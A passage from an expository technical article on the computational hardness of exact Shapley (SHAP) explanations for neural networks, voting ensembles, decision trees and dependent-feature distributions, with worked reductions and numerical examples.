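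On its own, this argument has the same limits as the proof for logistic regression, which needs very large weights and rules out only very precise answers. Networks with more than one layer can be hard to explain even when their weights are small.

### Small weights do not help

Many networks use ReLU neurons instead of sigmoid ones. A ReLU neuron outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise, so $\text{ReLU}(t)=\max(0,t)$. Two layers of these neurons can reproduce any CNF formula on inputs of 0 and 1. For ($x_1$ OR $x_2$) AND ($x_2$ OR $x_3$), the network is

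$$f(x)=\text{ReLU}\big(1-\text{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)-\text{ReLU}(1-x_2-x_3)\big)$$

Each inner neuron outputs 1 if its clause is false and 0 if it is true. The outer neuron outputs 1 if every clause is true and 0 otherwise.

Bertossi and colleagues' hardness proof uses formulas of this kind, so it also applies to ReLU networks in which every weight is −1 and every bias is 1. Computing Shapley scores for these networks is #P-hard even under the uniform distribution.

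Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* They prove that voting ensembles of linear classifiers are #P-hard to explain even when the weights are small whole numbers. A single ReLU network can simulate such an ensemble, so ReLU networks are at least as hard to explain.

### Hardness without a distribution

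All the hardness proofs so far add up the scores to recover the model's average output. This does not work for the baseline value function, where the scores sum to $f(x)-f(r)$, which takes only two runs of the model to compute. A hardness proof for baseline scores therefore has to use the value of an individual score.

Marzouk and colleagues use weighted voting games. A player is a dummy if it never turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Deciding whether a player is a dummy is coNP-complete. The problem is in coNP because a single losing coalition that the player turns into a winning one proves that the answer is "no".

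If the input $x$ is all ones and the reference input $r$ is all zeros, the features in the coalition equal 1 and the rest equal 0. The baseline scores for a threshold classifier are then the Shapley–Shubik indices, which are positive for every player except dummies. A sigmoid only approximates a threshold, so even a dummy gets a small positive score. The proof uses a sigmoid steep enough to distinguish a dummy's score from that of any other player.

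For $N$ players with whole-number weights $n_j$ and quota $q$, the network is

$$f(z)=\sigma\Big(2\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\cdot\Big(\sum_j n_jz_j-q+\frac12\Big)\Big)$$

A losing coalition's total is at most $q-1$, which gives an output of at most $\varepsilon$. A winning coalition's output is at least $1-\varepsilon$.

A dummy leaves every coalition on the same side of the quota, so it never changes the output by more than $\varepsilon$, and its score is at most $\varepsilon$. Any other player is decisive for at least one coalition, where it raises the output by at least $1-2\varepsilon$. It never lowers the output elsewhere, because no weight is negative. The smallest weight in the Shapley formula is $1/C_N$, where

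$$C_N=N\binom{N-1}{\lfloor (N-1)/2\rfloor}$$

so this player's score is at least $(1-2\varepsilon)/C_N$, which exceeds $\varepsilon$ whenever $\varepsilon<1/(C_N+2)$. (Marzouk and colleagues choose $1/(C_N+1)$, which is slightly too large for this bound, but a smaller value repairs the proof.)

The earlier example of a player with weight 1 among players with weight 10 shows both cases:

| Players' weights | Quota | $\varepsilon$ | Network's score for the small player | Dummy? |
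|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 10, 10 | 11 | 1/9 | 0.26 | no |
| 1, 10, 10, 10 | 16 | 1/15 | about $2\times10^{-11}$ | yes |

A polynomial-time algorithm for the baseline scores of sigmoid networks would therefore solve a coNP-complete problem, which is impossible unless P equals NP. The network in the proof has only one neuron, so the result also applies to logistic regression. As before, the dummy problem is hard only when the players' weights can be very large, and the proof rules out only very precise answers because $\varepsilon$ roughly halves with each additional player.

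### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time. At each step it updates a list of numbers $h$, its hidden state, using the same weights every time. In the ReLU version, reading the symbol $s$ changes the state to

$$h\leftarrow\text{ReLU}(Wh+v_s)$$

where the matrix $W$ and the vectors $v_s$ are fixed. After the last symbol, the network outputs 1 if a weighted sum of the final state is at least 0, and 0 otherwise.

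Marzouk and colleagues build a recurrent network that reproduces a weighted voting game exactly. Player $j$'s weight has to be added at step $j$, but the network's own weights never change, so they move the running total one neuron along at each step. Neuron $j+1$ receives the total from neuron $j$ and adds $n_j$ if the current symbol is 1. After $N$ steps, neuron $N+1$ holds the coalition's total weight. One more neuron always holds the value 1, and the output rule multiplies it by the quota and subtracts the result from the total.

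Here a player's baseline score is positive exactly when the player is not a dummy, and no $\varepsilon$ is needed. Even deciding whether a score is positive is therefore coNP-hard. The scores are also the players' Shapley–Shubik indices, so computing them is #P-hard by Deng and Papadimitriou's theorem.

For independent features, Marzouk and colleagues reduce the question of whether a network accepts at least one string of a given length $n$ to computing Shapley scores under the uniform distribution. If the network accepts an arbitrarily chosen string $x$ of that length, the answer is yes. If it rejects $x$, the scores for $x$ sum to its output, 0, minus the proportion of length-$n$ strings that it accepts, so the sum is 0 exactly when it accepts none.

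It remains to show that the question is hard. The proof uses the closest string problem, which is NP-hard: given several strings of length $n$ and a number $k$, is there a string that differs from each of them in at most $k$ positions? The network has one block of neurons for each given string $w$. Each block uses the conveyor-belt method to count the positions in which the input differs from $w$, and its final value is

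$$\text{ReLU}(\text{number of differences}-k)$$

This is 0 if the input is close enough to $w$ and at least 1 otherwise. The output rule subtracts all the blocks' final values from 1/2, so the network accepts only if they are all 0.

For the strings 000, 011 and 101 with $k=1$, the only string within one change of all three is 001, so the network accepts one string in eight. It rejects 000, so its three scores sum to −1/8. If we add the string 110 to the list, no string is close enough to all four, so the scores for 000 sum to 0.

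The largest number in this network is $k$, which never has to be larger than $n$, so recurrent networks are hard to explain even when their weights are small.

### Majority votes

Van den Broeck and colleagues list random forests among the tractable models, assuming that the forest averages its trees' outputs. However, random forests are often used as classifiers, in which each tree votes for a class and the forest outputs the class with the most votes. Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Updates on the Complexity of SHAP Scores*, point out that the tractability proof does not cover this case and prove that computing SHAP scores for such forests is #P-hard.

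The proof turns any CNF formula with $m$ clauses into a forest of $2m-1$ trees. For each clause, one tree votes 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise. The other $m-1$ trees always vote 0. A majority takes $m$ votes, so the forest outputs 1 exactly when every clause is true. Under the uniform distribution, its Shapley scores therefore determine the number of assignments that satisfy the formula.

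If the formula has no satisfying assignment, this forest always outputs 0, so one could object that it is a trivial classifier. Huang and Marques-Silva therefore give a second construction, which adds a third class and a feature that switches the forest to that class. The new forest's output is never constant, and a fast algorithm for computing its scores would still decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

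Exact Shapley values are also hard to compute for weighted voting and for boosted trees that choose the class with the largest total, because both can simulate a majority vote.

Marzouk and colleagues adapt the first construction to the baseline value function. They start from 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas with three variables or negated variables per clause, and add one feature $x_{n+1}$ to the formula's $n$ variables. Each clause's tree now votes 1 only if the clause is true and $x_{n+1}=1$, and $m-1$ trees still always vote 0. The input $x$ is again all ones, and $r$ is all zeros.

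Without the extra feature, every tree votes 0. When it joins a set $S$ of variables, the output rises to 1 if setting the variables in $S$ to 1 and the others to 0 satisfies the formula, and otherwise stays at 0. The score of the extra feature is therefore

$$\phi_{n+1}=\sum_{S\text{ satisfies the formula}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|)!}{(n+1)!}$$

All the terms are positive, so the score is positive exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

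Two small formulas show how this works, with two variables per clause to keep them short. The first is ($x_1$ OR $x_2$) AND (NOT $x_1$ OR NOT $x_2$), which is true when exactly one variable is 1. It has two clauses, so its forest has three trees and a majority takes two votes. The second formula adds the clauses ($x_1$ OR NOT $x_2$) and (NOT $x_1$ OR $x_2$), which makes it unsatisfiable. Its forest has seven trees, and a majority takes four votes. The table shows the votes for 1 after the extra feature $x_3$ has joined:

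| Variables in $S$ | Shapley weight | First forest: votes for 1 (of 3) | Second forest: votes for 1 (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| $x_1$ | 1/6 | 2 | 3 |
| $x_2$ | 1/6 | 2 | 3 |
| both | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |

In the first forest, adding the extra feature changes the vote from losing to winning for two of the four sets, so its score is $\frac16+\frac16=\frac13$. In the second forest, adding it always leaves the total one vote short of winning, so its score is 0.

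The same method works for ReLU networks. If the extra feature replaces the outer neuron's bias of 1 in the two-layer network for a CNF formula, the network outputs 1 only if that feature is 1 and every clause is true. The feature's baseline score is then positive exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

### Explaining the vote share instead

Suppose that, instead of the winning class, the two forests output the share of trees that vote 1. Shapley values are linear, so we can score each tree separately and average the results. The extra feature then scores 4/9 in the first forest and 3/7 in the second. Both scores are easy to compute, even for large forests, but they don't show whether the votes ever reach a majority, because averaging over trees loses information about which trees vote 1 on the same input.

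Exact Shapley values for a random forest's vote share can be computed in polynomial time, but computing them for its decision is #P-hard. Choosing which of the two to explain resembles choosing between log-odds and probabilities in logistic regression.

In soft voting, each tree outputs a probability and the ensemble averages these probabilities. Marzouk and colleagues describe soft-voting ensembles as easier to explain than hard-voting ones, which is true if the ensemble outputs the average itself. Bassan and colleagues show that if the ensemble instead compares the average with a threshold to choose a class, it is as hard to explain as a hard-voting ensemble.

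Applying a sigmoid can also make exact scores hard to compute. Boosted-tree classifiers commonly add up their trees' outputs and use a sigmoid to turn the sum into a probability. A tree with a single test can output $w_i$ if $x_i=1$ and 0 otherwise, so a sum of such trees followed by a sigmoid can reproduce any logistic regression. Exact scores are therefore #P-hard for the probability, even though they are easy to compute for the sum.

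### Fewer trees or smaller trees

In the 3-SAT construction, no tree needs more than four tests on any path. Accordingly, Bassan and colleagues find that voting ensembles remain #P-hard to explain even when their trees have constant size.

Limiting the number of trees does help. Every input ends in one leaf of each tree, so $k$ trees with at most $\ell$ leaves each allow at most $\ell^k$ combinations of leaves. With independent features, we can compute the probability of each combination and add up the probabilities of those in which class 1 wins. This gives the forest's average output, and by the earlier equivalence, we can compute Shapley scores from such averages. For any fixed $k$, the whole computation takes polynomial time.

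Three trees with 100 leaves each have at most a million combinations of leaves, but a forest of 100 such trees could have $10^{200}$. Bassan and colleagues also show that, under a standard conjecture, any algorithm's running time must have an exponent that grows with the number of trees, $k$. They suggest using a few deep trees rather than many shallow ones when exact explanations matter.

This advice does not extend to linear classifiers, since even a single one can be hard to explain.

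### Trained networks

The networks and forests in these proofs encode formulas, voting games or lists of strings. No theorem described here shows that training on loan records, for example, produces similar models. If exact Shapley values are hard to compute for a class of models, they are also hard to compute for every larger class, but not necessarily for a smaller one, and the networks people train are a small part of all possible networks.

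The theorems also concern growth, and say nothing about a fixed small number of features.

Marzouk and colleagues assume that every feature has finitely many values, but note that their hardness results for neural networks also hold when features can be continuous.

### Other architectures

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) extends the theory to binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. These networks remain hard to explain even with a constant number of layers. A later section describes restrictions on their width and connections that make exact computation feasible.

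There appears to be no comparable published theorem specific to transformers, the architecture behind large language models. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) calls exact Shapley values infeasible for models with many features, but only because the number of terms in the definition grows exponentially, which does not prove hardness.

There is still good reason to expect transformers to be hard to explain exactly in general. Their attention layers can gather information from all input positions into one, and the layers that follow are ordinary feed-forward networks. If a transformer is wide enough to hold all the features in one position, those layers should be able to evaluate a CNF formula much as the two-layer ReLU network does. This argument requires the width to grow with the number of features, so it does not settle the case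 of fixed-width transformers with inputs of growing length.

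## What happens when features depend on one another?

The fast methods for conditional scores described so far all assume that features are independent, but in real data they rarely are. For the ten loan applicants in the first example, treating income and home ownership as independent would have changed the conditional score for income from 0.35 to 0.5 and the score for home ownership from 0.15 to 0.

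That shortcut is quick, and some software offers it. *shapr* (2025) describes a package for estimating conditional Shapley values that includes the shortcut for reference, but recommends against using it because it often gives incorrect conditional scores on real data.

Exact Shapley values that account for dependence between features are hard to compute. Under two very simple kinds of dependence, this is true even for a model whose output is just one of its inputs.

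### Naive Bayes distributions

Naive Bayes, which appeared earlier as a classifier, can also describe a population. One feature, $X_0$, influences all the others, which are independent of one another once $X_0$ is known. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that, with this distribution and the model $f(x)=x_0$, deciding whether the score of feature 0 exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard.

The ten applicants are a small example of this, with income as $X_0$, home ownership as $X_1$ and a model that outputs income. If the features were independent, the scores would require almost no computation, because feature 0 would score $x_0-\mathbb{E}(X_0)$ and every other feature would score 0.

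Suppose there are $n$ other features and the instance is all ones. Once feature 0 is known, the value is 1, so adding it to $S$ changes the value by $1-\Pr(X_0=1\mid X_S=1)$. Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(X_0=1\mid X_S=1)=\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\Pr(X_0=1)}{\Pr(X_0=0)}+\sum_{i\in S}\log\frac{\Pr(X_i=1\mid X_0=1)}{\Pr(X_i=1\mid X_0=0)}\Big)$$

For the ten applicants, the first term is 0 because half of them have an income. The term for home ownership is $\log(0.8/0.2)=\log 4$, and $\sigma(\log 4)=0.8$, which is the value in the original table.

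The right side is a logistic regression whose input is the coalition $S$. The score of feature 0 is 1 minus its average over all coalitions, so the number partitioning argument works again. We choose the probabilities so that the weights are $mk_i$ and the intercept is $-mc-m/2$, as before. The sigmoids for a coalition and its complement again add up to almost 1, or to almost 0 if the two split the numbers equally. The two coalitions also have the same Shapley weight. If $P$ is the set of solutions, this gives

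$$\phi_0\approx\frac12+\frac12\sum_{S\in P}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|)!}{(n+1)!}$$

With $m=10$, the numbers 1, 2 and 3, which split equally into 1 + 2 and 3, give a score of 0.583. The numbers 1, 1 and 4 have the same total but no equal split, and they give 0.501. An algorithm that could always tell whether the score is clearly above 1/2 could also solve the partitioning problem.

The increase in score that counts as "clear" shrinks as the list grows. With fifty numbers, a single split may raise the score by only about $1.6\times10^{-16}$, so the theorem again rules out only very precise answers. The proof also uses enormous likelihood ratios, as it does for naive Bayes classifiers, and the distribution has to store them as logarithms.

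Only dividing the total score among the features is hard. The total itself is $1-\Pr(X_0=1)$, which we can read off the distribution, and computing any single $v(S)$ takes one sum and one sigmoid.

Richer families of distributions contain naive Bayes as a special case, so they inherit its hardness. In a Bayesian network, a graph shows which features directly influence which, and naive Bayes is the network in which feature 0 points to all the others. Markov networks and factor graphs multiply factors that each involve a few features, and one factor for each pair $(X_0,X_i)$ is enough to express naive Bayes. Probabilistic circuits build a distribution from weighted sums and products. Some of these families were designed to make conditional probabilities easy to compute, but a Shapley score combines exponentially many of those probabilities.

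Restricting the model doesn't help either. The proof covers any model class that contains a function depending only on feature $X_0$, such as a linear regression with one nonzero weight or a decision tree with one test. The easy formula for linear regression therefore no longer applies. Van den Broeck and colleagues also address the objection that $X_0$, the class variable, would rarely be among a model's inputs. They hide $X_0$, let the model output an observed feature that copies it, and prove the same hardness.

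### Using the data itself as the distribution

A more common choice is to use the data set's empirical distribution instead of a modelled one. Then $v(S)$ is the model's average output over the rows that agree with the instance on $S$. With $m$ rows, at most $m$ inputs have positive probability, compared with up to $2^n$ under naive Bayes.

Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that it is #P-hard by showing that it is equivalent to a problem about formulas. They give each row $i$ of the table a variable $U_i$ and each column $j$ a variable $V_j$. Suppose again that the instance is all ones. For every 0 at row $i$ and column $j$, the formula has the clause ($U_i$ OR $V_j$). This is a positive partitioned 2CNF formula, meaning that each clause has two variables, one from each group, and neither is negated.

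Take a data set of three applicants:

| | Income ($V_1$) | Home ($V_2$) | Guarantor ($V_3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1 ($U_1$) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Applicant 2 ($U_2$) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Applicant 3 ($U_3$) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Its four zeros give the formula

($U_2$ OR $V_2$) AND ($U_2$ OR $V_3$) AND ($U_3$ OR $V_1$) AND ($U_3$ OR $V_3$)

The link to explanations comes from the variables that an assignment makes false. Let $S$ be the set of columns, and $T$ the set of rows, whose variables are false. A clause is false if its row is in $T$ and its column is in $S$. So the formula is true exactly when every applicant in $T$ has a 1 in every column of $S$, that is, matches applicant 1 on $S$. If $r(S)$ applicants match applicant 1 on $S$, then $T$ can be any subset of them, which gives $2^{r(S)}$ choices.

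The last column of the next table gives $v(S)$ for a model that outputs income, when we explain applicant 1:

| Features in $S$ | Matching applicants | Choices of $T$ | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 2, 3 | 8 | 2/3 |
| income | 1, 2 | 4 | 1 |
| home | 1, 3 | 4 | 1/2 |
| guarantor | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| any two (three sets) | 1 | 2 for each set | 1 |
| all three | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The choices add up to 26, so 26 of the 64 possible assignments satisfy the formula. The scores are 7/36 for income, −2/36 for the home and 7/36 for the guarantor. The guarantor gets as much credit as income because only applicant 1 has one, so knowing that the applicant has a guarantor identifies the applicant.

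Both calculations depend on the number of matching rows. The score has $r(S)$ in its denominators and the formula has it in an exponent, and interpolation converts one into the other. If each $U_i$ is true with probability $1/(1+s)$ and each $V_j$ with probability $1/(1+t)$, independently, then the probability that the formula $\Phi$ is true satisfies

$$\sum_{S}(1+s)^{r(S)}\,t^{|S|}=(1+s)^m(1+t)^n\,\Pr(\Phi)$$

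Both sides of the example equal 26 when $s=t=1$. Evaluating the right side for $m+1$ values of $s$ and $n+1$ values of $t$ determines the polynomial, and therefore the number of coalitions of each size that match each number of rows.

These numbers are enough to compute a score. Shapley values are linear in the model, so we can split the model into one function per row that outputs 1 on that row and 0 on the others. For applicant 1's function, $v(S)$ is $1/r(S)$. The remaining calculations need the same numbers for smaller tables, and setting a variable's probability to 1 effectively deletes its row or column.

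Proving hardness requires the opposite reduction, from counting a formula's satisfying assignments to computing scores. The solver returns sums that mix coalitions with different numbers of matching rows. Adding $g$ rows of ones to the table changes each denominator from $r(S)$ to $r(S)+g$, so repeating this for several values of $g$ gives enough equations to separate the coalitions by number of matches. Adding columns of ones and zeros separates them by size in the same way. Provan and Ball showed in 1983 that counting the satisfying assignments of positive partitioned 2CNF formulas is #P-hard, so computing the scores is #P-hard too.

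Computing the average output still takes only one pass over the data, but this no longer makes explanations easy to compute, so the equivalence between averages and explanations fails here. The interpolation proof no longer works because fixing a feature's value removes every row with a different value, which changes the distribution of the other features.

Unlike the naive Bayes proof, this one uses no huge numbers, since the table contains only zeros and ones. But it does need a table with many rows and many features. With 20 features and a million rows, we can scan the data for each of the 1,048,576 coalitions, which is slow but possible. With 20 rows and a thousand features, we can instead enumerate the sets of rows $T$ and, for each set, count the columns that contain only ones in those rows.

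Exact scores of this kind also have a statistical weakness. In a table with many features, a few of them usually identify a single row, as the guarantor did. For most coalitions, $v(S)$ is then just the model's output for the person being explained, which reflects little about the population. Packages such as *shapr* estimate the conditional distributions or the conditional averages instead.

### Markov chains

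Some features come in a natural order, such as monthly records or the letters of a word. In a Markov chain, each feature depends on the past only through the feature just before it:

$$\Pr(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\Pr(x_1)\prod_{i=1}^{n-1}\Pr(x_{i+1}\mid x_i)$$

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2024) gave the first polynomial-time algorithms for exact conditional scores with dependent features. The algorithms cover decision trees, disjoint DNFs and weighted automata.

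The algorithms work because a known position cuts the chain in two. Suppose a string has five letters, of which we know the first, third and fifth: a#a#b, with # for an unknown letter. Once we know the third letter, the first tells us nothing more about the fifth. Therefore

$$\Pr(\text{a\#a\#b})=\Pr(X_1=a)\,\Pr(X_3=a\mid X_1=a)\,\Pr(X_5=b\mid X_3=a)$$

Each factor involves one gap and the letters at its two ends.

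A model that outputs one of its input features shows how much this helps. Suppose an applicant's record states whether they had an income in each of twelve months, and the model outputs the value for the latest month. Half of all applicants have an income in any given month, and an applicant's status stays the same from one month to the next with probability 0.9. We want to explain the output for an applicant who had an income in all twelve months.

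For the score of the latest month, there are 2,048 coalitions of earlier months. But only the most recent known month matters. If it lies $d$ months back, the probability of an income in the latest month is $(1+0.8^d)/2$. In a random ordering of the features, the most recent known month is $d$ months back with probability $1/(d(d+1))$, because that month must come first and the latest month second among the $d+1$ months concerned. With probability 1/12, no earlier month is known. The score is therefore

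$$1-\sum_{d=1}^{11}\frac{1}{d(d+1)}\cdot\frac{1+0.8^d}{2}-\frac1{12}\cdot\frac12\approx0.202$$

The calculation needs only twelve cases instead of 2,048 coalitions. The Shapley values sum to $1-\frac12=\frac12$, so the earlier months share the remaining 0.298, although the model ignores them. Under naive Bayes, every known feature would add its own term inside the sigmoid, so the coalitions could not be grouped this way.

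Weighted automata are a much broader class of models. A weighted automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and multiplies a vector by a matrix chosen by that symbol. Its output is

$$f(w)=\alpha^{\mathsf T}A_{w_1}A_{w_2}\cdots A_{w_n}\beta$$

with fixed vectors $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Products and sums of such functions are again weighted automata, and so it is easy to sum one over all strings of a given length. The scores nearly fit this framework. We need to sum $f(w)\Pr(w)$ over all strings that fit a coalition's pattern, divide by the probability of the pattern, and add up the results over all patterns with the same number of known positions.

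The division is difficult because the reciprocal of a function computed by a weighted automaton cannot, in general, be computed by a weighted automaton. Marzouk and de la Higuera avoid this problem by using the factorization above. At each known position, they multiply by the reciprocal of the factor for the gap that has just ended. The automaton has to track the current position, the last known position and the symbol found there, so about $n^2$ states per symbol are enough. They also assume that every initial and transition probability is positive, which prevents division by zero.

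Decision trees reduce to this case. A disjoint DNF is an OR of ANDs, at most one of which can be true at a time. We can turn a tree into a disjoint DNF by writing an AND for each path to an accepting leaf. The condition $x_2$ AND NOT $x_4$ on five features is the pattern #1#0#, which a small automaton can check. Because at most one pattern fits any input, adding up the automata gives the tree's output. The tree may test the features in any order, but the features have to form a chain, and there is no obvious reason why income, home ownership and a guarantor would form one.

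Marzouk and de la Higuera seem too optimistic in suggesting that their construction extends easily to chains with a slightly longer memory, such as *n*-gram models of text, in which each word depends on the previous few. If each symbol depends on the previous two, one known symbol no longer separates the past from the future, because the symbol after it also depends on the unknown symbol before it. The last known position and its symbol are then not enough to compute the next factor.

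### Hidden states

Hidden Markov models are common in speech recognition and biology. Their unobserved state follows a Markov chain, and each feature depends on the state at its own step. Observing a feature gives evidence about the state but usually doesn't determine it, so earlier observations remain relevant and the chain does not split.

Both of the hard distributions above can be written as hidden Markov models. For naive Bayes, the hidden state is the class, which never changes. The first feature reveals the state, and each later feature is a noisy signal of it. For an empirical distribution, the hidden state is a row number, chosen at random at the start and then fixed, and step $j$ outputs that row's entry in column $j$.

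Marzouk and colleagues list conditional scores under hidden Markov models as #P-hard for decision trees, linear regression and weighted automata, whereas interventional and baseline scores for the same models can be computed in polynomial time. The shape of the dependence graph alone doesn't explain why some distributions are easy and others hard. A chain and a naive Bayes star are both trees, but in the star, many coalitions leave the centre unknown, and then every known feature affects the prediction of the centre.

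### When the probabilities themselves are uncertain

Even if we assume that features are independent, we must still estimate each feature's probability, usually from a sample. In *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024) study the case where each probability is known only to lie in some interval.

Their example fits a lender who rejects anyone with two or more of three warning signs $x$, $y$ and $z$. For an applicant with none of them, the score of $z$ is

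$$\phi_z=\frac{p_z}{6}\big(3p_x+3p_y-4p_xp_y\big)$$

where $p_x$, $p_y$ and $p_z$ are the probabilities of the signs in the population. With $p_x=p_y=1/2$ and $p_z=3/4$, the absence of $z$ scores 0.25 and the absence of $x$ or $y$ scores 0.19 each. If $p_z$ is 1/4 instead, $z$ drops to 0.08 and the others to 0.15. The most important feature has become the least important, with the same model and the same applicant.

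With independent binary features, the score is always a polynomial in which no probability is squared. If we hold all the probabilities but one fixed, the score is a straight line in the remaining one, so its extremes are at the ends of the interval. Repeating this for each probability shows that the largest and smallest scores occur at corners of the box of possible values. Suppose $p_y=1$, $p_x$ is between 1/3 and 1/2, and $p_z$ is between 1/3 and 2/3:

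| | $p_z=1/3$ | $p_z=2/3$ |
|---|---|---|
| $p_x=1/3$ | 0.148 | 0.296 |
| $p_x=1/2$ | 0.139 | 0.278 |

The score of $z$ is therefore somewhere between 0.139 and 0.296.

For a decision tree, computing the score at one corner takes polynomial time, but $n$ uncertain probabilities give $2^n$ corners. Cifuentes and colleagues prove that deciding whether the score can reach a given threshold is NP-complete for decision trees. The problem is in NP because a corner where the score reaches the threshold can be checked in polynomial time.

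The hardness proof uses the vertex cover problem, which asks whether a graph has $k$ nodes that together touch every edge. Each node becomes a feature whose probability can be anything from 0 to 1, and a probability of 0 means the node is in the cover. Cifuentes and colleagues construct a tree for which each edge $\{u,v\}$ subtracts a multiple of $p_up_v$ from the score. This penalty disappears only if at least one end of the edge is in the cover. The score also loses a smaller amount that grows with the number of nodes in the cover. It can therefore reach a suitably chosen threshold only if the graph has a cover of at most $k$ nodes.

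Similar arguments apply to simpler questions about decision trees. It is NP-complete to decide whether a feature's score is positive under one admissible distribution and negative under another. It is also NP-complete to decide whether the score is exactly 0 under some admissible distribution. It is coNP-complete to decide whether one feature scores at least as high as another under every admissible distribution.

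With few features, checking every corner is still practical. Cifuentes and colleagues trained a decision tree on the California Housing data, which has 20,640 rows and eight features, after reducing every feature to two values. They estimated each feature's probability from five random samples and used the spread of the estimates to set its interval. They then computed the scores of 20 randomly chosen entries at all 256 corners. With samples of 0.4% of the data, the top two features of one entry, closeness to the ocean and median income, had overlapping score intervals, and they switched order at four corners. With samples of 6.4%, the intervals no longer overlapped.

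The order of two features can be certain even when their intervals overlap, since both scores have to come from the same distribution. For the same entry, the interval for the age of the housing overlapped with those of three other features, yet its score was never below theirs at any corner. With samples of 12.8%, the full ranking still depended on the choice of distribution for ten of the 20 entries. With 6.4%, the top three could change for four entries. These figures assume that the features are independent, though Cifuentes and colleagues acknowledge there is no reason to expect this in housing data. They keep the assumption because computing the scores is already intractable under naive Bayes, even when the probabilities are known exactly.

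A different kind of uncertainty takes much less computation to handle. In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) keep the feature distribution and the tree's tests fixed and let the predictions at the leaves vary. A leaf with 20 positive cases out of 60 predicts 1/3. One more case of unknown class could change that to anything from 20/61 to 21/61. The user chooses how many such cases to add in total, and the aim is to find the lowest and highest score that any placement of them could produce.

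There are many possible placements, but we can find the extreme scores by adding the cases one at a time, always to the leaf where the next case moves the score furthest. This works because the score is a weighted sum of the leaf predictions, so each leaf contributes separately, and because each additional case in a leaf widens that leaf's interval by less than the one before. No such step-by-step method works in general for uncertain feature probabilities, because they are multiplied together along the paths of the tree, and the best choice for one can depend on all the others. Zhu and colleagues use interventional scores, which equal the conditional ones when features are independent.

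## Does the choice of value function change the difficulty?

The previous section showed that conditional scores can be hard to compute even for a model that outputs one of its own inputs. The interventional scores of the same model, $f(x)=x_0$, follow directly from the formula for linear regression:

$$\phi_0=x_0-\mathbb{E}(X_0),\qquad \phi_i=0\ \text{ for } i\neq 0$$

The derivation of that formula for interventional scores did not assume independence, so this holds for every distribution, including those that make the conditional scores hard to compute. For the applicant with twelve months of income records, the latest month now scores 0.5 instead of 0.202, and the earlier months score 0.

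The difference comes from a denominator. As sums over complete inputs $z$, the two value functions are

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\sum_z\Pr(z)\,f(x_S;z_{\bar S}),\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\frac{1}{\Pr(x_S)}\sum_{z:\,z_S=x_S}\Pr(z)\,f(z)$$

The conditional version divides by a probability that changes with $S$, whereas the interventional version uses the same weights $\Pr(z)$ for every $S$. In the interventional version, we can therefore compute the baseline scores against each reference input $z$ and then average them. For a data set with $m$ rows, this takes $m$ baseline computations, however strongly the columns depend on one another.

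Whether a baseline value function makes exact Shapley values easier to compute depends on the model. Baseline Shapley values are already hard to compute for neural networks and voting ensembles, but they are easy for decision trees.

### One leaf at a time

A tree's output is a sum over its leaves, where each leaf contributes its prediction $c$ if the input reaches it and 0 otherwise. Shapley values are linear, so we can compute them for each leaf separately and add them up.

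The baseline value function runs the tree on a mixture that takes the features in $S$ from the instance $x$ and the others from the reference input $r$. For each feature on the path to a given leaf, there are four possibilities:

- Both $x$ and $r$ pass the path's tests on the feature, so it makes no difference.
- Only $x$ passes, so the mixture can reach the leaf only if the feature is in $S$. Let $A$ be the set of these features and $a$ its size.
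- Only $r$ passes, so the mixture can reach the leaf only if the feature is not in $S$. Let $B$ be the set of these features and $b$ its size.
- Neither passes, so no mixture reaches the leaf, and it adds nothing to any score.

Unless the last case occurs, the leaf contributes $c$ exactly when $S$ contains all of $A$ and none of $B$. Features outside $A$ and $B$ score 0, so only the $(a+b)!$ orderings of $A$ and $B$ matter. A feature in $A$ switches the contribution on if it arrives after the rest of $A$ and before all of $B$, which happens in $(a-1)!\,b!$ orderings. A feature in $B$ switches it off if it arrives after all of $A$ and before the rest of $B$, which happens in $a!\,(b-1)!$ orderings. Therefore

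$$\phi_i=c\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\ \text{ for } i\in A,\qquad \phi_i=-c\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}\ \text{ for } i\in B$$

In the earlier tree for the lender who requires an income and either a home or a guarantor, two leaves approve. Let the instance have all three features and the reference input none:

| Approving leaf | $A$ | $B$ | Income | Home | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, home | income, home | none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
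| Income, no home, guarantor | income, guarantor | home | 1/6 | −1/3 | 1/6 |
| Total | | | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The totals match the voting-power indices computed earlier for the same rule.

*Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) proves the leaf formula and shows how to collect the contributions of all the leaves in one walk down the tree. Where $x$ and $r$ take the same branch, the walk follows it. Where they take different branches, the walk visits both, adding the tested feature to $A$ on $x$'s branch and to $B$ on $r$'s branch. If the feature is already in $A$, the walk takes only $x$'s branch, and if it is already in $B$, only $r$'s. This skips the leaves that contribute nothing. With some further bookkeeping, the time for one reference input is proportional to the number of nodes in the tree.

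The last step is to average over the background data. For the earlier data set of three applicants, the first applicant's scores under the lender's rule are:

| Reference input | Income | Home | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1 (all three) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Applicant 2 (income only) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Applicant 3 (home only) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Interventional score (average)** | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
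| **Conditional score** | 5/36 | 5/36 | 7/18 |

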